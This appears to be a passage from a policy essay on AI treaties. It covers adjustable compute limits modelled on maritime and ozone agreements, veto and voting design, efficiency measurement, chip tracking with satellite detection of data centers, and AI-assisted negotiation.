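A 1996 protocol on how much shipowners must pay for accidents offers a partial answer. It lets governments raise the amounts through acceptance by silence, but limits increases to 6% a year, compounded from 1996, and caps the amounts at three times their original level. Each government could therefore calculate, before joining, the most it might ever have to accept. In 2012 governments raised the amounts by 51%, and the change took effect in 2015.

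Negotiators of an AI treaty could set similar bounds, such as letting a technical body lower a compute limit by at most a factor of ten each year. Governments would be afraid of wide bounds, but narrow ones might not keep up with efficiency gains. Separate majorities, like those in the ozone treaty, would help states that fear being outvoted. They would work less well for AI because the United States and China dominate the field and each would probably insist on a veto, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes.

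That would put the same rivals in charge of the technical body. New START's commission could not meet once Russia refused to attend, and the CCW's experts could write only what every delegation would accept. The two governments could still remove a director-general who had emergency powers. The best remedy is to agree in advance on what happens when they disagree. If the limit falls on schedule unless both sides vote to stop it, the treaty keeps working during a deadlock. But both sides would have to accept that default at the beginning, when they know least about which of them it will hurt.

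### Measuring and policing a moving limit

Whoever measures efficiency would have great influence over a limit tied to it. The ozone treaty's scientific panels could rely on atmospheric measurements that any country with the right instruments could repeat. With AI, the limit would restrict the companies that know most about training efficiency, and they publish less than they used to. A company that reported slow progress could keep its limit higher. A government with no leading companies would have to trust figures from a rival's industry.

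Independent test runs would reduce this problem, because inspectors could train small models themselves and compare the results each year. These tests might still miss methods that work only at large scale. A fixed schedule avoids arguments about measurement and the risk that someone manipulates the result, but its numbers are more likely to be wrong.

A moving line may also be a weaker *focal point*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an outcome that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. A limit of "less than 4.6 × 10^21 operations this year" does not stand out the way "no gas" does. The Montreal Protocol's schedules had a natural end at zero, so even a government that disputed a yearly figure knew what the final limit would be. A compute limit has no such end point, because states want to keep using AI. Publishing the schedule years ahead would help, but a small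 violation would still be easier to excuse than a breach of a complete ban.

As the limit falls, inspection becomes harder for some chips than for others. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into monitoring known data centers, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two can still work as the limit falls, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips that inspectors could track each chip from the factory. Finding hidden chips is the main difficulty, because a lower limit requires inspectors to find smaller facilities. Satellites can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100s by its large cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 is harder to identify because it has the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels use.

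Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, which leaves 4.5 million missing from public records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of those. Countries that signed a treaty now would have to find the remaining chips early, before the treaty's limit fell so low that even small groups of them were dangerous.

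### Could AI speed up the negotiators?

If AI is making treaties obsolete, diplomats might use it to write and check them faster. A model could search a draft for loopholes, compare versions in several languages, or test a proposed limit before officials adopt it by designing a chip that falls just outside it. It might also catch ordinary mistakes, like the wrong cross-references BIS had to correct in 2024.

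Evidence that AI can bring people to agreement comes mainly from outside diplomacy. In a 2024 study by Google DeepMind, a model used the opinions of small groups of British residents on divisive political questions to write statements for them to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. That is encouraging, but diplomats have to follow instructions from their governments, whereas the participants spoke for themselves and could change their minds.

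Drafting did not hold up the CCW conference in November either. AI might shorten the technical work before such a meeting from months to days, but governments would still need time to consult their armed forces, persuade their legislatures and decide whether they trusted the other side. They might also be slower to trust a text that a rival's AI had helped to write.

Some evidence on verification comes from a program by Joshua Clymer, described by Koopmanschap and Barten, that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every facility in its test set that could draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test set was small, and nobody was trying to hide the facilities. Automated searches could let inspectors cover whole countries quickly, but so far they work best on the facilities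 that inspectors could most easily find without them.
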